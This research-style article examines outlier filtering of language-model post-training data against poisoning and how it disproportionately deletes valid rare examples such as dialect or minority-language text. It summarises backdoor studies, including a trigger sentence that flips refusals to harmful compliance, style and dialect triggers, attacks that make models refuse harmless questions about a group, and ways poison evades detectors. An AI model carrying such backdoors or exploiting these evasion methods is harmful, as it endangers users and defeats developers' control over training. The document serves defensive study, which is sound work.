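# Collateral damage from outlier filtering of post-training data

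## Post-training data, poisoning, and filters that remove unusual examples

Outlier filtering is a defence against tampering with the data that shapes a language model's behaviour. A developer scores every training example by how unusual it looks, deletes the highest-scoring examples and trains on the rest. The method reasonably assumes that an example planted by an attacker will probably differ measurably from ordinary ones. But many legitimate examples are unusual too, such as a question in Yoruba in a mostly English dataset or a forty-line proof in a dataset of short chats. A filter that deletes these along with the planted examples does collateral damage, and the amount matters to anyone who trains a model on data from strangers.

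A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word over a huge body of text, much of it from the web. Post-training then teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. This stage usually combines supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, each of which needs its own kind of data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes a post-training collection made up of these three kinds of data.

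### Demonstrations, preference data and reinforcement-learning prompts

A demonstration is a prompt paired with a response that the model learns to imitate. The prompt might be "Rewrite this recipe for six people instead of four", and the response is the rewritten recipe. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model to give each response y a higher probability after its prompt x. Training minimises the average loss over all examples. An example's loss is −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to y after x, so the loss is large when the model was very unlikely to produce the response.

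Preference data consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair labelled to show which response is better. For the prompt "Why does bread go stale?", a labeller might prefer a short, correct answer to a rambling one. Developers either train the language model on these pairs directly or use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses the way the labellers would.

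A reinforcement-learning prompt comes with no response to copy. The model makes its own attempts, and a program or another model scores them. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a full account of one post-training recipe at Amazon, gives the example of a request for exactly three paragraphs, each under 40 words, with the word "therefore" appearing once. A few lines of Python can check all of that. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, distinguishes preference tuning, where a learned model of taste scores the responses, from this checkable kind of reinforcement learning, where a program such as a unit test does.

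Outsiders can contribute to all of this material. Chang and colleagues took all 9.01 million of their demonstrations, as released, from 17 public datasets, several of which already contained responses from other organisations' models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists public and private datasets and text from other models among the sources of training data for Claude Fable 5.1, and describes crowd workers who choose between responses. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) added the chats and coding sessions of consumers who allow that use to its sources of training data. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes that ordinary users supply the preference labels by comparing two answers on screen as they work.

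Reinforcement learning also brings in outside material through environments, which package tasks with a method for scoring them. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports training on 147 environments, most of them built in-house. Nearly all the open-source environments added had problems, including incomplete task descriptions and missing reference solutions. The paper treats these as early difficulties and does not suggest sabotage. Still, a contributor who supplies the scoring method also decides what the model is rewarded for.

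### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning means placing examples in a training set so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. A backdoor is poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, so the model passes ordinary tests. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* that as few as a hundred poisoned examples could create a backdoor in a model that trains on user submissions.

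Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned both fine-tuning and preference data in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. Their fine-tuning set held 24,500 demonstrations, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. In some of those 4,500, they appended the sentence "I need an honest answer, no games." to the request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. After they poisoned just 2% of the refusals (90 examples), the fine-tuned model complied with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the sentence and almost none that lacked it. To poison the preference data, they swapped the labels on pairs whose prompt contained the trigger, leaving the text of the responses unchanged. The two attacks reinforced each other. Clean preference training after the poisoned fine-tuning reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero, but poisoning both stages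 restored it.

A backdoor trigger has to be rare in normal use, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in the glossary of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, written for the US standards agency NIST. If it were common, the backdoor would activate all the time and someone would notice. But a trigger need not be an odd string of characters. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists long templates, topics and even a change of language among the triggers in recent attacks, and suggests treating a trigger as a condition on the input. This is a problem for defenders, because much legitimate data is also on a rare topic or in a rare language.

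### The score and the threshold

A general outlier filter gives each example x a score s(x), which measures how unusual the example is. It removes x if s(x) is greater than a threshold t, and the model is trained on the remaining examples. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes this scheme for classifiers, and it applies to language models with little change. For a preference pair, x includes the prompt, both responses and the label.

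One simple outlier score represents each example's text as a list of numbers and measures how far that list is from the dataset's average. The developer normally computes the average from the same dataset that needs cleaning, including the poisoned examples. An example's score therefore depends on the rest of the dataset. The same Yoruba question is an outlier among English questions but ordinary among Yoruba ones.

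Four numbers describe how well such a filter works:

- **Recall** is the share of poisoned examples that the filter removes.
- **False positive rate** is the share of clean examples that the filter removes.
- **Precision** is the share of removed examples that were in fact poisoned.
- **Retention gap** is the difference between two groups in the share of their clean examples that survive the filter.

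Suppose a dataset holds 10,000 demonstrations, including 100 that an attacker added. Most of the demonstrations are in standard English, and some are in a minority dialect. The counts in this example are invented.

| Examples | Before filtering | Removed | Kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean, majority group | 9,000 | 270 | 8,730 |
| Clean, minority group | 900 | 225 | 675 |
| Poisoned | 100 | 90 | 10 |
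| All | 10,000 | 585 | 9,415 |

Recall is 90/100, or 90%. The filter removes 270 + 225 = 495 of the 9,900 clean examples, so the false positive rate is 5%. Precision is 90/585, about 15%. The filter keeps 97% of the clean examples in the majority group and 75% in the minority group, a retention gap of 22 percentage points.

The filter removes nine tenths of the poison and only 5% of the clean data, but that 5% is an average of 3% for the majority and 25% for the minority. The average is close to the majority's rate because the majority supplies ten times as many examples. Filtering reduces the minority's share of the clean data from 9.1% to 7.2%, which a developer can't see from the overall false positive rate without counting the groups separately.

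Precision is low here for a different reason, namely that poison is scarce. If p is the share of the dataset that is poisoned, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p)).

With r and f fixed, precision falls as p falls. The experiment by Sanderson and colleagues had 90 poisoned demonstrations among 24,500. A filter with the invented recall and false positive rate above would catch 81 of the 90 and delete about 1,220 clean demonstrations, roughly fifteen for each poisoned one caught. Even a fairly good outlier filter will usually remove more clean examples than poisoned ones.

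Lowering the threshold t removes more poisoned examples but also more clean ones, so recall and the false positive rate rise together. The curve that plots one against the other over all thresholds is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A developer can draw it only when the poisoned examples are known, which in practice means an experiment where researchers planted them. On a real dataset, the developer sees 585 deletions but doesn't know which 90 were poisoned.

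Inspecting flagged examples by hand helps when there is time for it. Chang and colleagues screened their demonstrations for overlap with the test questions they planned to use, to check for leaked answers rather than poisoning. The screen flagged 11,874 demonstrations as matches for one coding test, and an automatic rule would have deleted them all. The team inspected the matches, found that they came from generic testing code in a single task, and kept the examples.

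### Poison filters, quality filters and harmful-content filters

Developers remove data for several reasons, which papers do not always distinguish. A poison filter removes examples that show signs of tampering. A quality filter removes text judged poor, whether or not anyone suspects an attack. A harmful-content filter removes material such as weapon instructions or sexual content involving children, typically by comparing each example with a written policy. Of these filters, only the poison filter has an opponent trying to get a particular example past it.

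*Rufus-Air* describes several quality filters for post-training data. For the reasoning stage, Chang and colleagues dropped every prompt for which a strong teacher model earned no reward, on the grounds that the task was probably faulty or too difficult. They also dropped prompts that their own model never solved or solved more than 80% of the time. They removed about a third of the 112,052 examples in one public preference dataset because responses were missing, empty or otherwise degenerate. They also screened their reasoning problems for "policy issues", which is closer to harmful-content filtering.

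Different kinds of filter can treat the same example differently. If a user asks how to make a nerve agent and the assistant declines, a harmful-content filter may delete the example because of the request, although the refusal is what the developer wants the model to learn. A preference pair with a swapped label can consist of two fluent, harmless responses, in which case neither a harmful-content filter nor a quality filter that checks only the text would detect a problem. A quality filter that relies on a teacher model may reject a correct solution to a very hard problem if the teacher cannot solve it.

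For this reason, evidence about one kind of filter applies only partly to another. If a study found that a quality filter deletes dialect text at twice the rate of standard English, it would show that a score can separate people's writing by dialect without anyone intending it. That lesson would apply to poison filters too, since they may well respond to the same features of the text. But the factor of two would be specific to that filter's score and threshold, and a poison filter would use a different score and probably remove less data. The effects of removing a third of a model's training data are a poor guide to the effects of removing a twentieth.

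The effect of filtering also depends on the size of the dataset. Pretraining sets are so large that a rare kind of text may survive heavy filtering in useful quantities. Post-training sets vary widely in size. Chang and colleagues had millions of demonstrations, but only about 2,200 questions for the stage that taught their model to search the web. Losing fifty unusual examples would remove about 2% of those questions, but only a tiny share of the demonstrations.

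When a model fails a reinforcement-learning prompt on every attempt, all the attempts earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that prompt under the common training methods that compare attempts with one another. Removing the prompt does little harm at that moment, but may do some later, since prompts that were hopeless at the start of the reasoning stage became solvable as the model improved. By contrast, a model can learn from a demonstration no matter how rarely it would have found the answer alone, because the demonstration supplies the answer.

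### The valid examples at risk

Most large datasets have a long tail of many kinds of example that each occur only a few times, including text in some dialects. African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada, with its own grammar and pronunciation. In AAL, "she be working late" means that she usually works late. A detector that treats standard English as the norm can give this sentence a high outlier score even though it is grammatical in AAL. Text in other languages can also score high when English dominates the dataset, and conversations that switch languages partway through are even more likely to do so.

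Rare skills can be harder to spot, because their examples may be in plain standard English. A dataset might contain a dozen demonstrations of repairing a program in an obsolete programming language or reading a tide table, and developers are unlikely to have labeled them or to count how many remain after filtering. Filters may also remove hard examples from common subjects. Mathematics is common in post-training data, but a correct solution to an olympiad problem may depend on a step to which the model assigns almost no probability. The solution then has a high loss, and a filter that uses loss as its outlier score may delete it for that reason alone.

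## Why valid rare examples and poisoned examples look alike to a detector

An outlier filter counts every example in a dataset equally when it estimates what is typical, so the largest group mostly determines the estimate. Members of a small group that differs from the rest therefore look unusual.

The simplest outlier score, distance from the dataset's average, shows how this works. Suppose a dataset consists of two clean groups that vary equally within themselves, and the averages of the two groups lie a distance D apart. If the smaller group makes up a share q of the data, the overall average lies qD from the majority's average and (1 − q)D from the minority's. With q at 5%, the minority's centre is 19 times as far from "typical" as the majority's. If the score is the squared distance, minority examples score higher on average by

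(1 − q)²D² − q²D² = (1 − 2q)D².

This excess is zero if the groups are the same size (q = ½) or do not differ (D = 0), and it approaches D² as the minority shrinks. A group therefore has to be both small and different to score high. Neural network detectors are more complicated, but a network that learns to predict or reconstruct the data trains on far more examples from the majority, which should have a similar effect.

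### A worked example with two groups

Suppose that 95% of the examples in an unpoisoned dataset have outlier scores that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of the other 5%, the minority, follow a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and the same standard deviation. The average minority example then scores higher than about 93% of the majority, but the two groups still overlap a good deal. The developer doesn't know that the dataset is unpoisoned and removes the examples with the top 5% of scores as a precaution.

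The threshold t has to satisfy

0.95 × [1 − Φ(t)] + 0.05 × [1 − Φ(t − 1.5)] = 0.05,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a value drawn from N(0,1) falls below z. The first term is the majority's contribution to the removals and the second is the minority's. If all the scores followed N(0,1), the answer would be t = 1.645. Here that threshold would remove 7% of the data, because so many minority examples lie above it, and t has to rise to about 1.84 to bring the total down to 5%. At that point the filter removes 1 − Φ(1.84), or 3.3%, of the majority and 1 − Φ(0.34), or 37%, of the minority.

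In a dataset of 10,000 examples, the filter would delete 316 of the 9,500 majority examples and 184 of the 500 minority examples. The minority makes up 5% of the data but 37% of the deletions, and its retention rate is about 34 percentage points lower than the majority's.

The next table varies the shift, which is the distance between the two groups' mean scores, and the minority's share of the data. The filter removes the top 5% in every row.

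| Minority share | Shift | Threshold | Majority removed | Minority removed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 0 | 1.64 | 5.0% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 1.68 | 4.6% | 12% |
| 5% | 1.0 | 1.74 | 4.1% | 23% |
| 5% | 1.5 | 1.84 | 3.3% | 37% |
| 5% | 2.0 | 1.95 | 2.5% | 52% |
| 1% | 1.5 | 1.68 | 4.6% | 43% |
| 10% | 1.5 | 2.02 | 2.2% | 30% |
| 20% | 1.5 | 2.31 | 1.0% | 21% |

Even a shift of half a standard deviation in the minority's average score, which would be easy to miss on a chart, makes the filter more than twice as likely to remove a minority example as a majority one. This is because the filter removes examples far out in the tail, where two bell curves with nearby centres differ most in proportion.

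Group size matters less in this table. A larger minority takes up more of the fixed number of removals, which raises the threshold and lowers the removal rate for both groups. But the table holds the shift constant, whereas in practice a larger minority would also pull the dataset's average towards itself and reduce the shift. The last three rows therefore probably understate the advantage of being a larger group.

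Suppose an attacker adds a few poisoned examples, too few to move the threshold much. If their scores follow N(3,1), the threshold of 1.84 removes 88% of them, but it also removes 37% of the minority. If their scores follow N(1.5,1), exactly like the minority's, then every threshold removes the same share of the poison as of the minority. To remove 90% of the poison, the developer would have to lower the threshold to about 0.22, which would also delete 90% of the minority and 41% of the majority.

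### Experiments on group size and group difference

In *FAIROD*, a paper on making outlier detection treat groups more equally, Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2021) simulated the effect of group size. They generated two equal-sized groups of points in a plane, then made one group larger relative to the other. As the imbalance grew, the smaller group's outlier scores rose, and the detector flagged its members increasingly often relative to members of the larger group.

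They also ran an ordinary detector, an autoencoder, on six datasets in which the majority outnumbered the minority by about four to one. An autoencoder is a network that compresses each record and then reconstructs it, and they used the reconstruction error as the outlier score. True outliers made up 5% of each dataset, and in the real-world data they were equally common in both groups. In one synthetic dataset, one of the two features differed between the groups but carried no information about which points were true outliers. The detector flagged 12.8% of the minority and 2.6% of the majority in that dataset. On a set of tweets, it flagged 10.2% of those in AAL and 3.7% of the rest.

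A dataset of web advertisements served as a control, because it had no natural groups and Shekhar and colleagues assigned its records to a "majority" and a "minority" at random. The detector flagged 2.9% of the majority and 3.2% of the minority. Being outnumbered four to one made almost no difference when the smaller group was otherwise the same, as the formula predicts when D = 0.

Some detectors compare an example with its nearest neighbours instead of with the whole dataset. In *Fair Outlier Detection*, P and Abraham (2020) explain how this can also disadvantage a small group. They imagine a dataset of 75% men and 25% women, where the similarity measure tends to place people of the same sex closer together. A somewhat unusual woman has fewer women near her than an equally unusual man has men, so her nearest neighbours include more men and lie farther away. The detector treats that sparseness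 as a sign of an outlier.

A detector can also fail to flag minority examples if the similarity measure places them close together. A hundred Yoruba questions written from one template might therefore survive a filter that would delete a hundred varied ones.

Liu, Zhou and Rekatsinas (2020), in *Picket*, measured the retention gap directly by comparing how many clean majority and minority records survived filtering. Picket is a filter for tabular data, such as survey answers. It hides one entry of a record at a time, predicts it from the others and scores the record by the size of the errors. Liu and colleagues took US census records and a household marketing survey, corrupted 20% of the records with random or systematic errors and had each of four detectors remove 20%. For each attribute, they defined the majority by adding the most common values until they covered more than 80% of the records,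 and treated the remaining values as the minority.

The table gives the results with random errors, in percentage points. A positive number means the filter kept a larger share of the majority. Liu and colleagues compared Picket with the other three detectors, which are standard methods.

| Attribute | Picket | Isolation forest | One-class SVM | Robust autoencoder |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Language (survey) | 37 | 56 | 47 | 8 |
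| Marital status (survey) | 14 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Ethnicity (survey) | 6 | 18 | 23 | 8 |
| Race (census) | 5 | 45 | 3 | 3 |
| Education (survey) | −2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Age (survey) | −2 | −7 | 1 | 0 |
| Type of employer (census) | 0 | 13 | 3 | 3 |

With systematic errors, Picket's gap for language grew to 48 points and its gap for marital status in the survey grew to 20. For age, education and type of employer, the gap stayed under 3 points with both kinds of error, and for age and education the minority did slightly better than the majority. A minority value evidently isn't enough by itself to get a record flagged. The gaps probably differ because a household's other answers predict its members' age and education better than they predict a rare home language, so the rare language produces a larger prediction error.

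The detectors also produce different gaps on the same records with the same kind of errors. For race, the isolation forest had a gap of 45 points, while the other three had gaps of 5 points or less. A developer who knows only that a group is small therefore cannot predict how much of it a given filter will remove. These are survey tables with accidental errors, and the filter removes a fifth of the data, more than most poison filters would, so the sizes of the gaps should not carry over to demonstrations, though the unevenness across attributes and detectors probably does.

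### Planted patterns and natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a better score alone cannot solve this problem, because without assumptions about the structure of natural data, no method can tell a planted trigger from a feature that was already in the data.

A feature can be defined as a function φ that returns 1 for inputs that have some property and 0 for all others. For photographs, "contains cat ears" is a feature. The support of φ in a training set S, written Φ(S), is the set of examples in S for which φ equals 1. Every backdoor trigger corresponds to a feature φₚ that equals 1 on exactly the inputs that contain the trigger. Finding the poisoned examples means finding the support of φₚ, but the definition does not distinguish φₚ from an ordinary feature such as "contains cat ears".

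Khaddaj and colleagues support the claim with demonstrations on image classifiers rather than a proof. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, without changing the labels. A model trained on these images was more likely to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a photograph of something else. The hats worked as a trigger, although each altered image was correctly labelled and plausibly showed a cat in a hat. In the other, they left the training data unchanged, and adding a tennis ball to a photograph was still enough to make a model answer "tennis ball".

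The same dataset could result from an attacker adding the cats in hats or from photographers who liked putting hats on cats. A detector that examines only the files must give the same result in both cases, so it either misses the attack or deletes valid data. To do better, it needs other information, such as who contributed the pictures or how often cats wear hats.

Every defence therefore relies on some assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues list those behind existing defences. Outlier filters typically assume that poisoned and clean examples lie apart in the model's internal representation, but an attacker who knows about the filter can try to prevent this separation. Some defences with mathematical guarantees assume that a model can do well using only features that appear in more examples than the attacker could plant. Khaddaj and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because many features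 that a model needs appear in only a few examples. A defence that ignores this long tail makes the model less accurate.

Their own proposal is to assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g_φ(k) be the model's average output on examples with feature φ when exactly k of its training examples have that feature, leaving out the example under test. The output here is the margin by which the correct class beats the best of the others. The strength of φ is the gain from one more such example:

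s_φ(k) = g_φ(k + 1) − g_φ(k).

If p training examples contain the trigger, the assumption is that for some δ > 0 and some fraction a between 0 and 1,

s_φₚ(a·p) ≥ δ + s_φ(a·p)

for every other feature φ that also has p examples. The reasoning is that a model with no poisoned examples should do badly on inputs with the trigger (by the attacker's standard), while a model with all p of them should do well, so at some point each added example must make a large difference. Given this assumption, Khaddaj and colleagues prove that a search over all sets of p examples has the poisoned set as its unique best answer. The proof also requires δ to be large compared with the error of a linear approximation that they use to predict how the choice of training examples affects the model.

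A natural feature can also be strong. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed, where one more photograph quickly improves accuracy on that breed, while one more photograph with sky in it changes very little. If the breed were a stronger feature than the trigger, the assumption would fail and the method would flag the breed's photographs. They accept this because such a feature would make a more effective trigger, so they see no reason for a defence to flag the weaker one instead. That is reasonable if the only aim is to stop manipulation, but a developer who wants the model to recognise the breed would lose the photographs most useful for learning it.

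The experiments tested the defence against three attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Poison made up 1.5% of the training images, and the defence removed the 10% with the highest scores, so at least 85% of the removed images were clean. In one attack, the defence raised accuracy on images with the trigger from 19.9% to 85.1% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 86.6% to 85.1%. Across the three attacks, accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.1 percentage points, probably in part because there were fewer images to train on. Because CIFAR-10 has only ten common classes, the experiments could not show what would happen to images of something like a rare breed.

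The assumption also failed in one attack with 5% poison. Khaddaj and colleagues trained their models on random halves of the dataset, which already contained more than enough poison to teach the backdoor fully. Adding one more poisoned image made no difference, so the backdoor's measured strength was close to zero. The strength reappeared when they used random subsets of 30% instead. A backdoor can evidently be effective and still look weak if the attacker plants more examples than it needs.

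In post-training data, a feature might be "the prompt is in Yoruba", and its strength would be how much one more Yoruba demonstration improves the model's answers to other Yoruba prompts. If the model has barely seen a language or skill, the first few dozen demonstrations could easily improve it more than any others in the dataset. Such data could therefore behave like a strong feature even if nobody planted it.

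### Rare registers as triggers

Poisoned text can look like valid but rare text when a backdoor's trigger is a style of writing. *Mind the Style of Text!*, by Qi (2021), introduced such backdoors. According to *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025), the attack uses a program to rewrite ordinary training sentences in the style of the Bible or of poetry while keeping their meaning, and it succeeds more than 90% of the time. Much of the early work on style triggers concerned text classifiers. More recently, in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in large language models using biblical, legal and informal styles, among others.

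*The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) lists archaic words, a formal tone, inverted word order and repetition among the features that make biblical English recognisable. A detector that measures how unexpected the words are will respond to all of these. It will respond the same way to a prompt from someone studying the King James Bible or writing a hymn, because it reduces everything unusual about a text to one score, which doesn't show why the text is unusual.

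A filter can also confuse AAL and other dialects with poisoned text. Like a style trigger, a dialect appears in many small choices of grammar and vocabulary throughout a text, so a filter cannot remove one suspicious word and keep the rest. Attackers have also used simpler grammatical patterns as triggers. *Pruning Strategies* describes a trigger that is a rare but correct sentence structure, with a subordinate clause at the front. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (2023), a survey, adds changes of tense, changes between active and passive voice, and the slightly formal English produced by translating a text into another language and back. Second-language writers and people who use translation software may well produce similar text for ordinary reasons.

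An attacker can also choose how unusual the poisoned examples are. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) notes that a very distinct style, such as biblical English, may make a more effective trigger but is easier to spot as an outlier, and that attackers can look for a "sweet spot" between the two. In the worked example, this means moving the poison's mean score from 3 towards 1.5, where the minority is. The closer the poison gets to the minority, the more valid text the developer has to delete to maintain recall.

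Some attacks use a minority's way of writing as the trigger. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) used African American Language (AAL). They added AAL prompts with toxic, stereotyped responses to a public instruction dataset. With 1% poison, or about 40 examples beside 4,000 clean ones, a small Llama model became markedly more toxic towards prompts in AAL, while its responses to standard English changed comparatively little. *BadLingual* (2025) uses a whole language as the trigger, so only people who write in that language activate the backdoor.

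A filter that used only the prompts and removed every example with such a trigger would remove the entire dialect or language. The attack would fail, but the model would also lose the clean data that teaches it to answer the targeted people properly. Abbas and colleagues generated their poisoned examples with GPT-4o, so a detector might find differences between imitated and real AAL, though an attacker could avoid that by copying real prompts. Poisoned and clean examples differ more dependably in their responses.

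### The regularity of poison

This suggests an objection to the whole argument, which is that poisoned examples are usually more uniform than valid rare ones. An attacker needs the model to learn a particular connection, so the poisoned examples have to push it repeatedly in the same direction, which valid rare examples usually don't do. Ninety Yoruba questions might ask about ninety different things and receive ninety different answers. The ninety poisoned demonstrations in the experiment by Sanderson and colleagues all contained the same sentence and all replaced a refusal with compliance.

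*Picket* offers some evidence that a detector can exploit this. Liu and colleagues found that records with random or systematic errors had unusually high prediction errors early in training, as one would expect of outliers, but that poisoned records had unusually low ones. They attribute the low errors to the fact that poisoned records that are effective but look normal tend to be concentrated in a few places in the data, so the network quickly learns to fit them. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang had already made the point about concentration for attacks on classifiers.

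Liu and colleagues therefore removed records at both ends of the scale. When they poisoned 20% of a wine-quality dataset, a simple classifier's accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5%, and this filtering brought it back to 75.0%. If poison in post-training data behaved the same way, a developer worried only about poison could remove the examples that the model learns suspiciously fast and keep most of the hard and rare ones. A filter that removed only high-loss examples would delete valid rare data and keep the poison.

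It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. The wine data was all numerical, and the attack was designed to lower a classifier's accuracy and used no trigger. Poisoned responses can push a language model in the same direction without sharing any wording. Harmful answers to ninety different requests, for instance, are all different texts, but the model should have refused every request. A detector that compares the texts might miss them, while one that measures their combined effect on the model could require a great deal of computation. Khaddaj and colleagues, for example, trained 100,000 small image models for each of their experiments.

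An attacker can also weaken the regularity by varying the trigger or the response, but only up to a point, because the model still has to learn the connection between them. The main strength of Khaddaj and colleagues' assumption is that the detector searches for a property the attack depends on.

Some valid data is harder to distinguish from poison because it is just as regular. This is normal in image classification, where every photograph of a rare breed pushes the model towards the same label. Conversations are more varied, but post-training sets also contain refusals, fixed output formats and tasks with one-word answers. For example, a developer might notice that a model gives out weapon instructions when people ask in Zulu, and add ninety Zulu requests that all receive the same short refusal. These examples pair a rare kind of prompt with a single repeated response, which is also the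 pattern a detector would look for in a backdoor.

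## What each kind of detector scores, and how much clean data it removes

Which valid examples a filter deletes depends on what it measures. A filter that scores word frequency should not flag a hard proof written in common words, and one that scores the model's loss may keep questions in a rare language if the model already handles that language well. In one set of published tests, a detector deleted none of the clean examples from a dataset of questions when it contained poison, but nearly half of them when it didn't.

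### Training loss

A loss filter runs a model over the training set and records how poorly it predicts each response. For a response y made up of L tokens (words or pieces of words), a common score is the average loss per token:

s(x, y) = −(1/L) · Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Dividing by the response length L keeps long responses from scoring high just because they are long. Poisoned responses often score high because they tend to contradict the rest of the data. Mislabelled examples often score high too, as do correct answers that are difficult or in a language or dialect the model has rarely seen.

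Wan and colleagues tested a filter that deletes the training examples with the highest loss. Their training set held about 5,000 examples from ten sentiment and toxicity datasets, plus 100 poisoned ones in which negative texts mentioning James Bond were labeled "positive". They trained an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters on this data for two epochs, then ranked the examples by loss. To remove half of the poison, they had to delete 6.3% of the training set. That is roughly 315 examples, including 50 poisoned ones, so the filter removed about 5% of the clean data and its precision was about 16%.

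After retraining on the remaining data, the model misclassified 35.2% of negative texts that mentioned Bond, compared with 92.8% without the filter. Validation accuracy fell by 3.0%, which suggests that some of the deleted clean examples were useful. Removing others probably did little harm, because Wan and colleagues had found many wrong labels in these datasets while looking for texts to poison.

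The result depended heavily on when they measured the loss. The table includes a later test by Al Mamun and colleagues, described below.

| Test | Model used to measure loss | Training data removed | Poison removed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Wan and colleagues | Before fine-tuning | 22.4% | 50% |
| Wan and colleagues | After 2 epochs | 6.3% | 50% |
| Wan and colleagues | After 6 epochs | 53.2% | 50% |
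| Al Mamun and colleagues | After 6 epochs | 50% | 48% |

Before fine-tuning, the model predicts almost everything in the dataset poorly, so poison doesn't stand out. After two epochs, it has learned the common patterns but not yet the poison. After six, it has also learned the poison, and the filter does slightly worse than deleting examples at random. The filter is useful when the model has learned the common patterns and little else, which is probably also when small groups of valid examples have their highest loss relative to the rest.

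Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, tested poisoned examples that teach a model to refuse harmless questions about a chosen group, such as men or supporters of a political party. They fine-tuned Llama-7B on 10,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, and discarded the half with the highest loss. This removed 48 of the poisoned examples, about as many as discarding half the data at random would, along with about 4,950 clean ones.

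Al Mamun and colleagues suggest that the base model could already refuse, so refusals were easy to learn and never had a high loss. This is plausible, but they measured the loss after six epochs, by which point the filter had also stopped working in Wan and colleagues' experiments. An earlier checkpoint might have worked better, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Either way, a developer who doesn't know what the attack looks like has no good way to pick the checkpoint.

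### Clusters of representations

CUBE, which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks at how a model represents each example internally. It first trains a model on the untrusted data, so that the model picks up any backdoor. It then takes each example's last hidden state, the list of numbers that the final layer computes from the text, and compresses these lists to a few dimensions. A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN looks for dense groups among them. CUBE keeps the largest group and deletes everything else, so the score has only two values:

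s(x) = 0 if x belongs to the largest cluster, and 1 otherwise.

This works if the clean data forms a single cluster. In *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) plotted the hidden states of a poisoned trivia dataset and found that the clean examples formed two clusters some distance apart. A rule that keeps only one cluster would delete the clean examples in the other.

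Trivia questions are all fairly similar, but a general post-training set mixes code, mathematics, casual chat and several languages, so it should form many more clusters. This kind of detector could then delete every example of one skill, whereas a loss filter is more likely to remove the hardest examples of each skill. Which skill the detector removes would depend on how the examples cluster and how many examples of each skill the dataset contains.

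### Spectral methods

Spectral signatures, a method from 2018, also starts from internal representations but gives each example a graded score. Let h(x) be the representation of x and μ the average over the dataset. The method finds the direction v along which the representations vary most (the top singular vector of the centred data) and computes

s(x) = [(h(x) − μ) · v]².

The vector v points towards the largest source of variation in the data, so poisoned examples score high when that source is the poison. A group that makes up a share q of the data and lies at a distance D from the rest adds about q(1 − q)D² to the variance in its own direction. If 2% of a dataset is in Yoruba and 0.4% is poisoned, and both groups lie equally far from the rest but in different directions, the Yoruba examples contribute about five times as much variance as the poison. The filter would then rank the Yoruba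 examples highest and could miss the poison altogether.

For image classifiers, defenders reduce this problem by running the method separately within each class, so that photographs of ships don't count as outliers among photographs of dogs. Most demonstrations have no class labels. A developer could first sort them by language or task, but only into groups that someone has thought of.

The original method also deletes a fixed number of examples, one and a half times the maximum number of poisoned examples the defender expects. At least a third of what it deletes is therefore clean, even if it works perfectly. In image tests in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021), spectral signatures deleted 7,281 clean examples and missed 30 poisoned ones in one case, and deleted 7,470 clean examples and missed 219 poisoned ones in another. Both cases had the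 same quota, so the filter deleted almost as many clean examples whether or not it found the poison.

An attacker can make filters based on representations fail. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2020) slightly altered training images so that the trained model would misclassify one chosen picture. The representations of the altered images were spread out like those of clean images, which reduced such filters to "almost-random guessing". A filter that guesses at random has to remove 90% of the clean data to remove 90% of the poison.

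### Gradients of single examples

An example's gradient is the direction in which training on that example alone would push the model's weights. Two recent detectors, GraCeFul and GradSentry, compute it for the output layer, a matrix W that converts a hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. For a text of T tokens, the gradient is

∇W = Σₜ (pₜ − eₜ) hₜᵀ,

where pₜ is the list of probabilities that the model assigns to possible tokens at position t, eₜ is a list with a 1 for the actual token and 0 everywhere else, and hₜ is the hidden state. Each term combines the model's error at one position with the context in which it made the error. Unlike CUBE, neither method has to train the model on the suspect data first.

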